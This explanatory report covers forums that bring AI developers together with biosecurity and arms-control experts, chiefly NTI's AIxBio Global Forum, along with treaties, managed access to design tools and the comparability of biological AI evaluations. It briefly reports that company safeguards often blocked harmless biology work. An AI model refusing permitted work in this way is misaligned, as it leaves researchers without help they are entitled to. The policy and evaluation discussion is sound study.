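# Unofficial and multistakeholder forums that bring AI developers together with biosecurity and disarmament experts

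## What are these forums, and why were they set up?

Since 2024 a few organisations have held meetings that bring the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) together with biologists, arms-control specialists and diplomats. Participants discuss how AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon and what companies and governments might do to prevent it, though the meetings cannot bind any company or government. The best known is the AIxBio Global Forum, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, first convened in 2024 with more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers. "AIxBio" is shorthand for the convergence of AI with the life sciences. Other meetings take place around treaty sessions in Geneva and The Hague, the Munich Security Conference and the international AI summits, or in private dialogues that include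 Chinese experts.

The organisers work outside official channels because only states belong to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, while a few companies hold most of the knowledge about what the newest AI models can do.

### The concern about AI and biology

Most of the public debate is about general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, which answer questions and carry out tasks in almost any field, including biology. Biological design tools are narrower models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genome sequences. Scientists use them to predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological parts. A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can filter what users ask of it as a safeguard, but many design tools come from academic groups that publish them for anyone to download. Greg Butchello, a programme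 officer at NTI, wrote before the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi that some developers may reject built-in guardrails because they fear delays or a worse experience for users.

Butchello also noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all warned that people could misuse their models to cause biological harm. Anthropic gave a detailed warning in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published in August 2026. Its model Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic concluded that it could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. The company therefore launched the model with an automated filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The August update cut these diversions by about 85 per cent, but requests in virology,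 toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Such a filter catches a lot of legitimate work because much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's example is captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can disguise a dangerous request as this kind of research.

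Developers and outside testers try to measure the danger with biological capability evaluations, which test how well an AI system performs tasks relevant to misuse. Testers may put expert-level questions to the model, or compare how far people get on a task with and without its help. They usually then judge whether the model has reached a set threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the level it calls CB-1, meaning the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it would in effect replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

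Some specialists think the effort is too narrow. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (2026) argued that companies and their advisers concentrate on a lone individual trying to start a pandemic and give much less attention to states and organised terrorist groups. They also pointed out that making a chemical weapon takes different technical steps from making a virus, so a test for one is a poor substitute for a test for the other. If they are right, a joint grade for chemical and biological risk, such as CB-1, can be no more reliable than the separate chemical tests behind it.

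### Two treaties without a seat for companies

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its 189 member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or to help anyone else get them. Each must also take the measures needed to prevent such activity at home. This last duty is the treaty's closest link to AI companies, because the BWC binds them only through any laws their governments pass to carry it out.

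These promises have very little institutional support. No international organisation exists to implement the convention (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The Implementation Support Unit itself gives mainly administrative support, from the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Member states created it in 2006, pay its whole budget, and agreed in 2022 to enlarge it from three people to four. There is no inspectorate, but a state that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. States also exchange information every year on laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants, though many send nothing. In a recent record year, 113 took part.

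Negotiators spent the 1990s working on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks stopped in 2001. In 2022 the member states tried again, creating a Working Group to draft measures on seven topics, including verification and scientific developments. The group is open to all member states and must adopt its report by consensus before the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has described consensus as a solution that "nobody likes but everyone can live with". Richard Guthrie has written daily reports on BWC meetings since 2006. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he recorded that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally, by the end of the August session. They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Even the agreed paragraphs are provisional, since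 no state has to stand by them if the whole report fails. Guthrie also cautions against calling the convention a failure. It is weak on paper, but biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century as many commentators feared.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is much better equipped. When it entered into force in 1997, its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written by the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA) for a student conference, lists the OPCW's main tasks as verifying the destruction of existing weapons, inspecting chemical plants, and giving member states assistance and protection.

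The CWC also has a Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 experts advise the OPCW's Director-General under Article VIII of the treaty (OPCW, 2018). When a subject needs closer study, the Director-General can ask for a temporary working group of board members and outside experts, through which people from industry can contribute to the treaty's work. The BWC has nothing comparable yet, though its members are negotiating a science and technology mechanism.

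Neither arrangement includes AI companies as members. The Working Group in Geneva consists of states, and a technologist who joins an expert group in The Hague can only advise governments, which may or may not act on the advice. Inspection would also be hard to extend to AI. An inspector can compare the tanks at a chemical plant with a declaration, but a model's ability to help with a weapon shows up only in testing, and the developer controls most of the access testers need.

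Hersman and Nelson describe the resulting gap. Companies have no access to the classified intelligence that would tell them which states and groups are seeking weapons and how. Governments do not fully understand the models and lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson want partnerships in which people with security clearances pool what each side knows. An international forum can do only part of this, because participants cannot share classified material with foreign experts. The forums therefore discuss test methods, safeguards and rules for access to powerful tools, which participants can talk about openly or in confidence.

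Ambassador Meyer described a similar problem when he opened the August 2026 session. He cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and states' collective ability to govern them. In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix argued that non-governmental bodies can help by explaining technical developments in terms that delegations can act on, and by supporting short-staffed ones. NTI is describing its own line of work, but the staff shortage is real. Guthrie found that several delegations at the August session had just one person available for most of the time.

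### What each format can do

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" according to who takes part. The U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* defines Track I as government-to-government contact through formal channels such as written documents, meetings and summits. Only Track I can produce a treaty or commit a state. But its delegates speak on instructions and often have little room to explore ideas their governments have not approved.

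Track II is dialogue among people who hold no government office. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, defined it as a way to fill the gap in official dialogue, according to *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy* by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), which runs such talks. In Track 1.5, officials join the non-officials but speak in a personal capacity. People use these terms loosely, and *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* counts even officials "acting in their private capacity" as possible Track II participants, though others would place them in Track 1.5.

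According to specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Track 1.5 talks let officials go beyond their talking points, try out an idea before it enters the policy process, and keep communicating if formal talks collapse. They add that Track II talks may be franker still, because no officials are present, and that the same participants can build trust over years. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began in Track II and ended in Track I. But neither unofficial track has the authority of official talks. USIP's Rosarie Tucci stresses the need for "transfer" mechanisms, such as confidential briefings, memos or speeches, to get ideas from these private talks to people with authority.

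These categories developed around conflicts between governments, and AI companies do not fit them well. A company's safety researcher is not an official and so belongs in Track II, but the company can change a model's safeguards within weeks, without a treaty. Unofficial talks could therefore produce a practical result sooner than official ones, provided the researcher can persuade colleagues at the company.

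A multistakeholder forum brings together companies, researchers, civil society and governments, often as standing members, whereas a dialogue has only two sides. No member can bind the rest. The web page for NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists the project's aims as a shared understanding of the risks, the spread of protective tools and practices, and the adoption of national and global rules. Such a forum can run technical working groups and publish recommendations, but it has to rely on persuasion to get them adopted.

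A side event is a meeting held during an official conference, open to delegates but separate from the negotiations. NTI used one on 13 August 2025, during a BWC Working Group session, to present the Forum's statement on AI and biosecurity to member states (NTI, 2025). Side events appeal to organisers because the people who negotiate the text are already at the conference. However, speakers cannot propose amendments, and a one-person delegation may have to choose between the side event and the negotiations. Some organisers also run tabletop exercises, in which participants respond step by step to an invented crisis.

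Many private meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, which organisation the speaker came from, or who else attended. Organisers who want stricter secrecy can hold a meeting off the record. The Rule helps company employees discuss a weakness in a product without the remark being attributed to them or their employer. It also makes the meetings hard for outsiders to judge, because a published summary can report that participants agreed on something without saying whether any of them were AI developers.

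### The forums at a glance

The table includes a working group on evaluation practice that NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, formed within the AIxBio Global Forum. NTI announced the group's launch on the same news page as *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. The dates and places of the chemical weapons meetings come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of an OPCW temporary working group on AI.

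| Forum | Organiser | First year | Format | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum | NTI | 2024 | Multistakeholder forum | International, run from Washington |
| Working group on evaluation practice | NTI and Concordia AI, with technical input from SecureBio | 2026 | Expert group within the Forum | Members from China, the EU, the UK and the US |
| Exercise and meetings at the Munich Security Conference | Various, beside the conference | Conference dates from 1963 | Tabletop exercise and side meetings | Munich |
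| Biosecurity meetings at the AI summits | Various, beside summits that governments host | First summit in 2023 | Side events | Changes with the host country |
| AIxBio side event at the BWC Working Group | NTI | 2025 | Side event | Geneva |
| Meeting of AI experts | OPCW | 2024 | Expert consultation | The Hague |
| Conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction | German Federal Foreign Office | 2024 | Government-hosted conference | Berlin |
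| Global Conference on AI and the CWC | Morocco and the OPCW | 2024 | Conference of governments, industry and researchers | Rabat |
| Temporary Working Group on AI | OPCW | 2025 | Expert advisory group | The Hague and Shanghai |
| Dialogues among American, Chinese and other experts | Several non-governmental bodies | Varies | Track II and Track 1.5 | Changes from meeting to meeting |

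## How does the AIxBio Global Forum work, and what has it produced?

A 2023 NTI report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, recommended creating the Forum. On 11 January 2024, NTI gathered specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and international security to plan it. The first full meeting took place online on 10 and 11 April, and participants included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They discussed the scope, structure and priorities of what NTI then called the International AI-Bio Forum, and they wanted it to include countries without advanced AI. One participant said that a country has to invest before it benefits from AI but will face the risks even if it doesn't invest.

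In early June, experts at NTI's annual biosecurity meeting in Cambridge, UK, reviewed NTI's drafts of a white paper on how to run the Forum and a research agenda. They also suggested pilot projects to make biological design tools safer. Two working groups met online in the autumn, and NTI announced another full meeting for December 2024. The activity list on the Forum's web page omits that meeting, but it also omits the autumn sessions, which did take place, so the omission is not evidence that NTI cancelled the meeting. The gaps in the list make it hard for an outsider to tell how often the full Forum meets.

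The Forum now has more than 25 members and two standing working groups, one on biological design tools and one on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. According to NTI, the groups prepare material for the full Forum to discuss, and the Forum can then issue statements and recommendations. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI added the separate group on evaluation practice.

### The 2024 white paper

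NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* sets out the plan for the Forum. It starts with the complaint that a handful of mostly Western countries led AI governance, while a few mostly Western companies and organisations worked on biological safeguards without a common strategy. Its goals are much the same as those on the Forum's web page today, but with more emphasis on a research agenda that the Forum would steer.

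To find a model, NTI compared seven existing organisations.

| Organisation | What it is | Strength, in NTI's view | Weakness, in NTI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Body with a secretariat inside the OECD | Worldwide membership with technical and social expertise | Makes no standards or tools and does not carry out its recommendations |
| Partnership on AI | Independent non-profit with company and non-profit members | Research and guidance for businesses | No standards or tools yet, and no governments |
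| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | Foundation that finances research with public and private money | Can address future risks and support new technology | Shapes markets instead of making standards or tools |
| World Institute for Nuclear Security | Independent membership organisation | Supports people who work with nuclear materials | Sets no standards and supports no research |
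| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | UN agency | Represents states and writes technical standards | Takes about two years or more to produce a standard |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | Independent foundation that works with industry and governments | Develops tools and tries to strengthen standards | May have limited reach without official ties to the UN |
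| World Economic Forum | Global non-profit | Brings business and government together | Makes no standards or tools |

Five of the seven set no standards, and NTI faulted four of those five for also producing no tools. The other two, ICAO and IBBIS, do set standards, but ICAO is slow and IBBIS has no official standing. NTI prioritized speed and recommended that the Forum start out like IBBIS or the World Economic Forum.

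NTI considered three options for the longer term. One was for the Forum to become part of a UN agency or another official standard-setting body, modeled on ICAO. All 193 ICAO members can attend its assembly, and a smaller elected council, which includes the states most important to air transport, makes decisions between sessions. NTI thought a similar arrangement could give every country a voice and still reflect where AI development is concentrated. Its concerns were that this route would be slow and that it would be hard to decide who should speak for the AI industry, which is much less clearly defined than aviation.

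Alternatively, the Forum could remain a small independent body. It could still act quickly and keep its focus, but it would have less influence over global norms. NTI accepted that such a body would have to justify itself by showing that its safeguards work and that others adopt them. The Forum could also join an existing initiative such as the Partnership on AI. That group already has a broad membership, but it has no particular interest in biosecurity and lacks the authority of a UN agency. NTI doubted that governments would agree on a new UN body in the present political climate, and it leaned towards an independent Forum supported by a growing group of willing states.

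According to the white paper, the Forum should become an independent entity with its own staff in "the next 2 to 3 years", which means between mid-2026 and mid-2027 if counted from mid-2024. At the end of August 2026, the Forum was still an NTI project, and its page on NTI's website listed no separate director, board or budget.

The white paper also discusses information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. Members could create such a hazard by describing a biological danger, a worrying answer from a model, or exactly how a safeguard works. Companies may also treat these details as trade secrets. NTI left the rules for handling this material to the Forum's first meetings. The problem is hard to solve because the details most useful to another developer are often the ones that would help someone defeat the safeguard. This is probably one reason the Forum publishes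 surveys and general statements rather than test results.

### The research agenda and the working groups

NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (draft, 29 May 2024) covers the development of an AI model, from data collection through training and testing to release, and the companies that make DNA to order. NTI lists open questions at each stage. Would leaving pathogen data out of the training set make a design tool less able to design pathogens, or just make it work less well? Who counts as a legitimate user, and who decides? How could a tool detect bad intent when its input is the positions of atoms rather than a sentence?

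NTI also listed the work already under way on each question. For large language models, this included work by company teams, government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. NTI listed far less for design tools and automated laboratories. It wrote "no coordinated effort" five times in the agenda, each time about one of these two areas. This helps explain why one of the Forum's first two working groups dealt only with design tools.

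That group met on 25 September 2024, and the group on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations met on 17 October. Nikki Teran, a consultant who wrote up both meetings for NTI, reported that more than 50 experts took part in total. The September group discussed how tools could record how a user arrived at a design and screen inputs and outputs. The October group wanted a reliable way to spot important technical advances, more standard methods for evaluating models (especially by third parties), and a clear general account of the risks. NTI has since followed up on each of these, with the horizon scans, the 2026 group on evaluation practice and the July 2025 statement.

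### Screening designs and recording their history

A biological design cannot hurt anyone until someone makes it. Most laboratories order their DNA from commercial suppliers, and responsible suppliers compare each order with known pathogens and toxins before shipping it. Design tools make this check less reliable because they can produce sequences that look unlike anything in nature.

One response is to screen earlier, inside the design tool, so that it refuses or flags risky requests or results. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024), an NTI report based on interviews with more than 20 experts, explains why this is difficult. Tool developers would need a widely shared database of dangerous structures and functions, which would itself be an information hazard. Scientists also cannot yet reliably predict what a biological sequence does. The report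 suggests starting more modestly, by screening for families of sequences that perform the same harmful function.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argued that keyword filters and output screening are fundamentally unsuited to biology, because nobody can predict biological function well enough and new threats will not match old ones. They instead proposed three tiers of checks on users, inspired by banks' anti-money-laundering rules. NTI has pursued both approaches. Jaime Yassif, NTI's vice president for biological policy in 2024, wrote in early 2026 that the organisation had developed a new screening method for design tools, alongside its work on who may use them.

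The metadata project is less scientifically demanding because it attaches a history to a design without trying to judge it. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues recommended a pilot, and Lattice Automation and NTI developed the idea into a draft data format with open-source software in *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025). The design tool would log who used it, which programs and settings they chose, the starting and final sequences, when they made each change, and the result of any earlier security check. The record could also state what the design is for, and it would be sent to the DNA supplier with the order.

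When a supplier receives a sequence that matches nothing in its database, it currently has to question the customer or make an informed guess. With the record, it could see that the customer had, for example, made a series of ordinary improvements to a common industrial enzyme. Honest customers might get their orders faster, and the supplier could spend its time on the unusual cases. The experts Carter and colleagues consulted broadly supported the idea, partly because scientists could also use such records to track designs and give credit for them.

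The record is only as reliable as the software that writes it, and Lattice Automation and NTI assume that nobody has tampered with the programs at either end. Users might also disguise their purpose, so Carter and colleagues wanted pilots to test whether someone could hide it within an otherwise normal record. Anyone who has the full code of an open-source tool can delete the part that keeps the record. A supplier could treat a missing record as a reason to ask more questions, but this would be practical only once most legitimate orders came with one.

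### Deciding who may use a tool

NTI's other main project is managed access, because users can remove the safeguards from any tool they can download in full. Carter and Butchello (2026) proposed four levels of risk in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. A level 1 tool might predict whether two proteins will interact, while a level 4 tool might have been trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory results to confirm its predictions. Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to reach levels 3 and 4.

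What a user must show depends on the risk level and the kind of access. Someone who downloads the model can change it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Someone who uses it through an application programming interface (API) sends requests to the host's computers and gets results back, so the host keeps the model and can watch for unusual use. The framework therefore lets API users meet the standard for the next risk level down.

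| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

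For the basic check, a developer would confirm an email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish that someone has a reason to use the tool, the developer would also verify their identity, perhaps with a video call or an official document, and look for signs that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would ask for evidence such as a grant or confirmation from a colleague. These checks are lighter than those DNA suppliers already run on their riskiest orders.

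Carter and Butchello acknowledge several difficulties. No established method exists for assigning a tool to a level, and many developers lack the expertise to do it well. Legitimacy checks tend to favour researchers at rich, well-known institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One expert wanted a person rather than an automated system to make these judgements. Hosting also costs money that academic laboratories rarely have once a grant ends. If an American government laboratory ran the shared platform, some foreign scientists might not trust it.

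Many scientists also think good research requires open code, since others need it to check and build on published work. When *Nature* published Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without the code, researchers protested, and the company promised to release the code and the weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. According to Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, an open-source competitor called Boltz-1 appeared six months after AlphaFold 3 with comparable abilities, and its developers had used a quarter of the computing power. Managed access can delay the spread of a capability, but it may not do so for long unless other developers follow the same rules.

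For this reason Yassif wants to manage access to data as well as models. Much of the data for future biological models does not exist yet, so its producers could set conditions from the start instead of trying to remove existing pathogen data from the internet. How broad the controls should be is unresolved. Many of the experts Carter and colleagues consulted in 2024 doubted that excluding pathogen data from training would help much, because design models are meant to work on biology that was not in their training data. If those experts are right, controls on pathogen data alone may achieve little, while broader controls would hinder a great deal of ordinary research.

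The Forum can claim only part of the credit for these projects. NTI's page *Reducing AIxBio Risks* lists both the metadata standard and the access framework as NTI pilot projects, separate from the Forum. The metadata project was already under way when the working group discussed it. Carter and Butchello were the framework's only authors, though they drew on more than 30 contributors. Sentinel Bio, which has a representative among the Forum's members, funded their paper. This is normal for a non-profit, though the white paper said that whoever leads the Forum should protect it from undue influence by any one organisation. When NTI released the framework, it planned to define the risk levels more clearly and to explore building a platform to demonstrate managed access.

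### The July 2025 statement

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) is the closest thing to a collective position. More than 35 experts signed it at its launch. They signed as individuals, so an Anthropic employee's signature, for instance, does not commit Anthropic.

The signatories make three main claims. First, AI could give a malicious person the knowledge and troubleshooting help to build a biological weapon faster. Second, it could make the worst attacks worse by helping someone design a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature. They think this could become feasible "within the next few years" without enough safeguards, though they call the timing uncertain and accept that building a designed virus is still not easy. Third, AI could weaken existing defences, including disease surveillance, medical treatments and the screening of DNA orders, which might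 make biological weapons more attractive. They also worry that AI agents carrying out research with little supervision could create dangers by accident. The statement cites no studies to support any of these claims.

The signatories make their request in one sentence at the end of the statement, calling on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance, technical safeguards and other approaches. They don't specify any law, test, deadline or sum of money, or say which group should do what, so a company could endorse the whole statement without changing its models.

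NTI's press release was more specific than the statement. It asked governments and private funders to pay for safeguards on biological AI tools, and life science funders to consider biosecurity when they award grants. NTI also wanted governments to promote good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. The experts did not sign these recommendations. The statement may be vague because people from the United States, China, Nigeria and India all had to be able to sign it. It works better as the general account of risk that the October 2024 working group had asked for than as a call to action.

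### The horizon scans

The Forum's most regular product is the *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, a series of surveys of where the technology is heading. For each scan, NTI reviews research and company reports and consults roughly 10 to 20 experts, according to the series' collection page. Members of the Forum's working group then comment on a draft. NTI intends to publish a scan every six months, for policymakers who cannot wait for peer-reviewed papers.

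Teran wrote the first, published in March 2026, after interviews and discussions with 21 experts in late 2025. By then, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were outscoring human specialists on a test of expert-level virology questions. Researchers had used Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, to design 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. Teran thought the most important trend was that language models were being connected to specialised biological tools, which lets a user describe a goal in ordinary words while an AI agent chooses and runs the software.

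She expected automated laboratories to take this further and to change how experiments are overseen. A trained scientist may now notice that an experiment looks dangerous and stop it. A laboratory that runs without people has nobody to do this, so its designers would have to build in safety checks.

Poor and patchy data were the main obstacle to progress. Models contain a lot of information about commonly studied organisms but much less about rare cases, which matter for both discovery and misuse. The experts disagreed about how much this limits AI. Some thought scientists already had enough data and needed only a better system to connect it, while others thought the data too messy for any major advance. They were also divided on whether Evo and similar models were revolutionary or disappointing, and on whether AI companies would maintain their voluntary safeguards as competition grew.

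NTI's spring *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), published in May, reported incremental progress. AI coding agents had made computational biology accessible to more people, although company safeguards often blocked harmless work too. More of the best models and data were privately held, which may keep some tools away from people who would misuse them but also leaves outsiders knowing less about what those tools can do. The main policy development was a US Senate bill, introduced on 4 February 2026, that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify customers. Critics had already pointed out that the bill relies on similarity to known sequences, a weakness that NTI's metadata project is meant to address.

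The spring scan also shows how quickly such a survey can go out of date. Its main text covers developments up to 1 April and describes incremental progress, and some experts had noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models with outside biological tools. On 16 April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology, along with a plug-in that links its coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, so NTI added a section headed "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities".

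The spring scan found mixed evidence in three recent studies of whether AI helps beginners. In a randomised trial, novices with access to a language model did not do significantly better at hands-on laboratory work than those without it. Another study found higher completion rates among people who used a model, but it was too small to rule out chance. A third found that models helped substantially with biology done on a computer. NTI considers such studies much more informative than written tests because they measure what people can do. However, the randomised trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about those released since.

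Several experts also told NTI that the field had put too much effort into measuring what models can do and too little into deciding how much risk is acceptable. Some companies have set their own thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. But without agreed limits, a government that receives a worrying test result has no settled basis for deciding whether to restrict the model, ask for better safeguards or do nothing.

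## Can evaluators in China, Europe and the United States compare their biological tests of AI?

Agreed limits on risk would be of little use if test scores from Beijing and London meant different things. In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI launched the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice to work on this problem, with technical input from SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out the group's terms. The participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, the UK and the US that develop or run such tests, and many of them have had little technical contact with one another.

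Governments already have a network for this kind of exchange, but China does not belong to it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) consists of the EU and nine countries, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers tests that software marks, but not safeguard tests or studies of human users, both of which the NTI group intends to cover.

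The organisers also run their own tests. Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks biological and other risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The US government has paid SecureBio to develop biological tests, and in February 2026 the European Commission's AI Office chose a consortium that includes SecureBio for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). Because the US and the EU share at least one supplier, their results should be easier to compare with each other than with China's.

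### Why one model can get two scores

NTI treats a model's score as the performance of one configured system under one procedure, though people often talk about it as a fixed property of the model. The system includes the model, its standing instructions, its settings, any tools it can use and any safeguards around it. The procedure includes the tasks, the effort testers put into getting good answers, the marking scheme and the baseline for comparison. Changing any part of the procedure, or any part of the system other than the model, can change the score.

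In an invented example, two institutes give the same model the same 200-question test. Each question contains five statements, which the model must mark true or false. The first institute lets the model search the web, switches off its safeguards, sets its reasoning effort (how much working-out it does before answering) to the maximum and gives partial credit. The model marks all five statements correctly on 120 questions and averages three out of five on the other 80, so the institute reports 84 per cent (840 of 1,000 statements). The second institute chooses differently on all four points and reports 40 per cent.

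| Change, added to those above it (all figures invented) | Questions fully right | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| First institute's set-up, with partial credit | 120 | 84% |
| Credit only when all five statements are right | 120 | 60% |
| No web search | 110 | 55% |
| Reasoning effort cut from maximum to high | 100 | 50% |
| Safeguards on, so that the model refuses 40 questions, including 20 it would have got right | 80 | 40% |

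The largest drop comes from the marking scheme, although the model's answers are the same in the first two rows. Someone who tossed a coin for every statement would score about 50 per cent with partial credit and about 3 per cent without it, so a reported score of 50 per cent could reflect guesswork or a fairly capable model. Refusals cause a similar problem. If the second institute left the 40 refused questions out of its total, it would report 80 out of 160, or 50 per cent, and the result would no longer show the effect of the safeguards.

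Test results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task on 30 per cent of tries has about an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries. NAAIMES also warns that the same model may have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it, for example because one company runs a compressed version.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their providers have added safeguards that refuse risky biology tasks. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological content filter off. A second institute that tested the public version with the filter on could get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the model was less capable in biology.

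Requiring identical settings at every institute would not always help. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same marking criteria when they compare models, but allows more freedom in how they obtain the answers. Evaluators who want to know the most each model can do may need to word the question differently for each model, because a prompt that suits one can handicap another. They then need to record their changes so that others can take them into account.

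Developers' own reports often lack this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard prepared in consultation with 23 experts, includes a three-page template for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with that standard. It found that all three gave some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

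Full reporting would explain many differences between scores, but two well-documented tests may still measure different abilities. One might test recall of facts about viruses, and another the ability to work out why an experiment failed. A model could score 70 per cent on both without being equally good at both tasks.

### Capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies

A capability evaluation measures what a model or configured system can do on a set of tasks. It can show progress from one generation of models to the next if the tests are comparable and still hard enough. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, although a harder group still distinguishes between models. NTI accepts a low score as evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the test was sensitive to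 that ability and the testers made a proper attempt to bring it out.

Safeguard evaluations test whether controls such as filters stop a model from giving harmful help under particular conditions. A good result shows little about what the model could do without those controls. This matters most for open-weight (downloadable) models, since users can remove their safeguards.

Some published verdicts draw on both kinds of evidence. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it could not rule out that most of the leading models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, citing the combination of extensive dual-use knowledge and weak safeguards in many of them. Anthropic's CB-1 level, by contrast, describes how far a model could help a person with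 basic technical training. An official who received both verdicts could not easily tell which was more serious.

Uplift studies measure how much AI access changes what people can do, compared with a control group. They come closer to the question governments care about, but their results depend heavily on the participants, the tasks and the length of the study. NTI's spring horizon scan described two such studies whose results appear to conflict, and their details help explain why.

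*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 participants with language models finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the ordinary internet. So few people finished that the results were compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without them, or multiplying it by 2.6. The participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

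*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used models of about the same generation but tasks that people could do at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Even so, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A capability test can therefore overstate what a beginner will get from a model, and a laboratory trial can give very different results from a written one.

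These findings also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not their only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

The choice of control group matters just as much. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared an early version of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, instead of comparing AI with the internet. The result was not statistically significant. Even a much larger trial of this kind would show only how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3. If both models helped a novice a great deal, the measured difference could still be zero.

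### What the group plans to produce

The first of the group's four lines of work is comparability. Participants will use published evaluations to try to establish which parts of a test must stay the same for a comparison to be valid, and which may differ if the evaluators report the differences. Where the evidence supports only a comparison of task scores, or no comparison at all, the group plans to say so and name the further study needed.

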